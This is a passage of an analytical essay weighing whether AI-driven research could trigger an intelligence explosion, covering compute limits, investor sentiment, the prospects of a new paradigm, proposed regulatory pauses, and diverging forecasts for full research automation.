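The other big difference from a zipper is that AI can help design its successor. But a feedback loop like this doesn't have to speed up. Steve Newman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, gives the example of a factory that spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in research that makes production 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and can't fund an accelerating series of improvements.

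In Forethought's model of when AI research would speed up, AI can do all the work of AI researchers, and the amount of hardware stays the same. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements come first, so the next doubling takes more work. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

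In this simplified version of the model, the first doubling takes six months.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.5 months | 1.9 months | 18 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 3 times | 9 months | 30 months | 79 months |

Forethought thinks the first row is closest to the truth, because AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown. But both are difficult to measure. Forethought's estimates of efficiency's doubling time range from 25 days for one video game to 16 months for image recognition. It also cites a study of algorithms in general, in which almost half of the types hardly improved over several decades. With the first row's numbers, efficiency would double infinitely many times within two years, so something outside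 the model has to slow it down.

Compute for experiments is the most likely limit. Suppose a research project is 60% thinking and programming and 40% waiting for training runs. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast. Forethought replies that better software also makes experiments faster and cheaper. AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, which would help if many current experiments are wasted.

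There would be no shortage of AIs to do research. Epoch estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. One per cent of those would be 330,000 to 1.7 million, far more than the staff of any AI developer. But Newman cites an estimate that staff made up only 18% of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them wouldn't save much money.

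Nathan Lambert, who helped train the open model Tülu 3, raises a different objection in *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He argues that AI learns best from tasks with a clear score, while AI research depends on studying messy data and developing intuitions. In the Tülu project, for instance, a small set of instruction-following examples unexpectedly made the model better at math. Lambert also doubts that companies will let AI systems spend billions of dollars' worth of scarce compute on their own research ideas.

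A commenter replied that the case for very fast progress already assumes AI that is better than people at the whole job, including the messy parts. *AI 2027* estimates that AI that can only program would speed up progress fivefold, though the commenter would put this at about threefold, and that AI that can do all of the research would speed it up about 25-fold. So the disagreement is mostly about how long it takes to get from the first kind of AI to the second. *AI 2027* estimates about five years of research at the human pace, and Lambert presumably expects much longer.

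The evidence from 2026 supports part of each view. METR estimates a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, which is more than Newman expected in the near term but much less than 25-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising rapidly. Newman suggested watching whether progress still depended on ever more spending, which he would count as evidence against a runaway loop. By that test, AI has not reached one, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute budgets are still growing three- to fourfold a year.

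### If investors lost confidence

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons that compute would stop growing before 2030. As with 450 mm wafers, the companies involved depend on each other's expectations. Chip makers, power companies and data centre builders invest because they expect AI developers to pay them, and developers can pay only if customers and investors keep providing money. On the day of the report about OpenAI's revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 12%. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, though the company was also in trouble over a Senate hearing.

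A loss of confidence would first hit projects that need new money. Companies would cancel data centres they hadn't started building, and OpenAI might have to shrink its training runs. Some of Anthropic's suppliers might never receive the payments they are counting on.

Existing chips and models would keep working if investors withdrew. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn almost $120 billion a year, and Google and Microsoft can pay for research from their other businesses. If failing companies sold their chips cheaply, researchers with less money could afford more experiments. The neural network researchers of the 1970s had no comparable income when their funders left.

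The comment on scaling laws projects that models in 2031 will use 200 to 400 times as much compute as current ones. A burst bubble could cut that increase by up to a factor of three, which would still leave it at 67-fold or more. The cut would delay compute by about a year at the growth rate implied by the lower projection. The commenter may be underestimating a crash, since suppliers who lose money once may refuse to expand again, as toolmakers did after the move to 300 mm wafers. But a funding crash would more likely slow AI for some years than stop it for decades.

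### Would a new paradigm take long?

Some researchers think current language models will never be able to do everything people can. Yann LeCun thinks that will require a different kind of deep learning, and Gary Marcus thinks it will require combining deep learning with something else. If they are right, AI progress could stall for lack of a new idea, even with plenty of money and compute.

Scott Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the wait might still be short. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old in 2026. Under Lindy's law, an equally important advance has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. He expects the wait to be shorter than these estimates because the field has far more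 researchers than before and AI will soon help them.

He also thinks developers would use a new idea quickly. The first transformer came five years before ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres. He expects that if language models stopped improving, there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already had. They have little reason to risk trying them while the old method still works.

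This is a good argument against assuming that a new paradigm must be decades away, but a weaker one for expecting little delay. The same formula gives a 31% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 20 years, and a 44% chance that the next one as big as deep learning does. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In those years, researchers had the right general idea but lacked a good training method, enough data and fast enough hardware. The alternatives that companies have now may also be missing something, and nobody can tell without trying them at scale.

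Alexander's best answer to this is that AI now has many more researchers. In 1970 only a few people worked on neural networks, while many companies now compete to find anything that improves AI. So another 43-year gap seems unlikely, but a delay of five or ten years is quite possible.

### Stopping by choice

People could also slow AI deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law for developers of the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

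The waiting period targets the feedback loop in AI research. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every six months. If all work stopped during the wait, each generation would take eight or nine months, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. But if AI were doing most of the research and new generations came every two months, the same wait could cut the pace by half or more.

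The US ban on supersonic flight changed little at first, because supersonic airliners were already failing. A law restricting AI could have a larger effect, because it would apply while companies are spending heavily. However, it would cover only developers under its jurisdiction, and it would be hard to maintain if companies elsewhere kept developing AI.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed an earlier call by Amodei to slow down, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Large developers could afford the testing more easily than small ones, which is a reason to examine the plan's details but doesn't show that the risks are invented.

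### How far apart the forecasts are

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that it will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That estimate depends heavily on their view that AI is already speeding up research at one developer.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

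The two forecasts are closer than their dates, 2027 and 2040, partly because the dates are for different events. AI could replace the best AI researchers years before it takes over every other job, since many of those jobs also need robots, permits or customers' trust. On the more comparable question of when AI will outperform human experts, Erdil gives a 20% chance, a little over half the lowest AI Futures estimate, although his deadline is a year later. Even the highest AI Futures estimate leaves a 35% chance that this will not happen before 2028.
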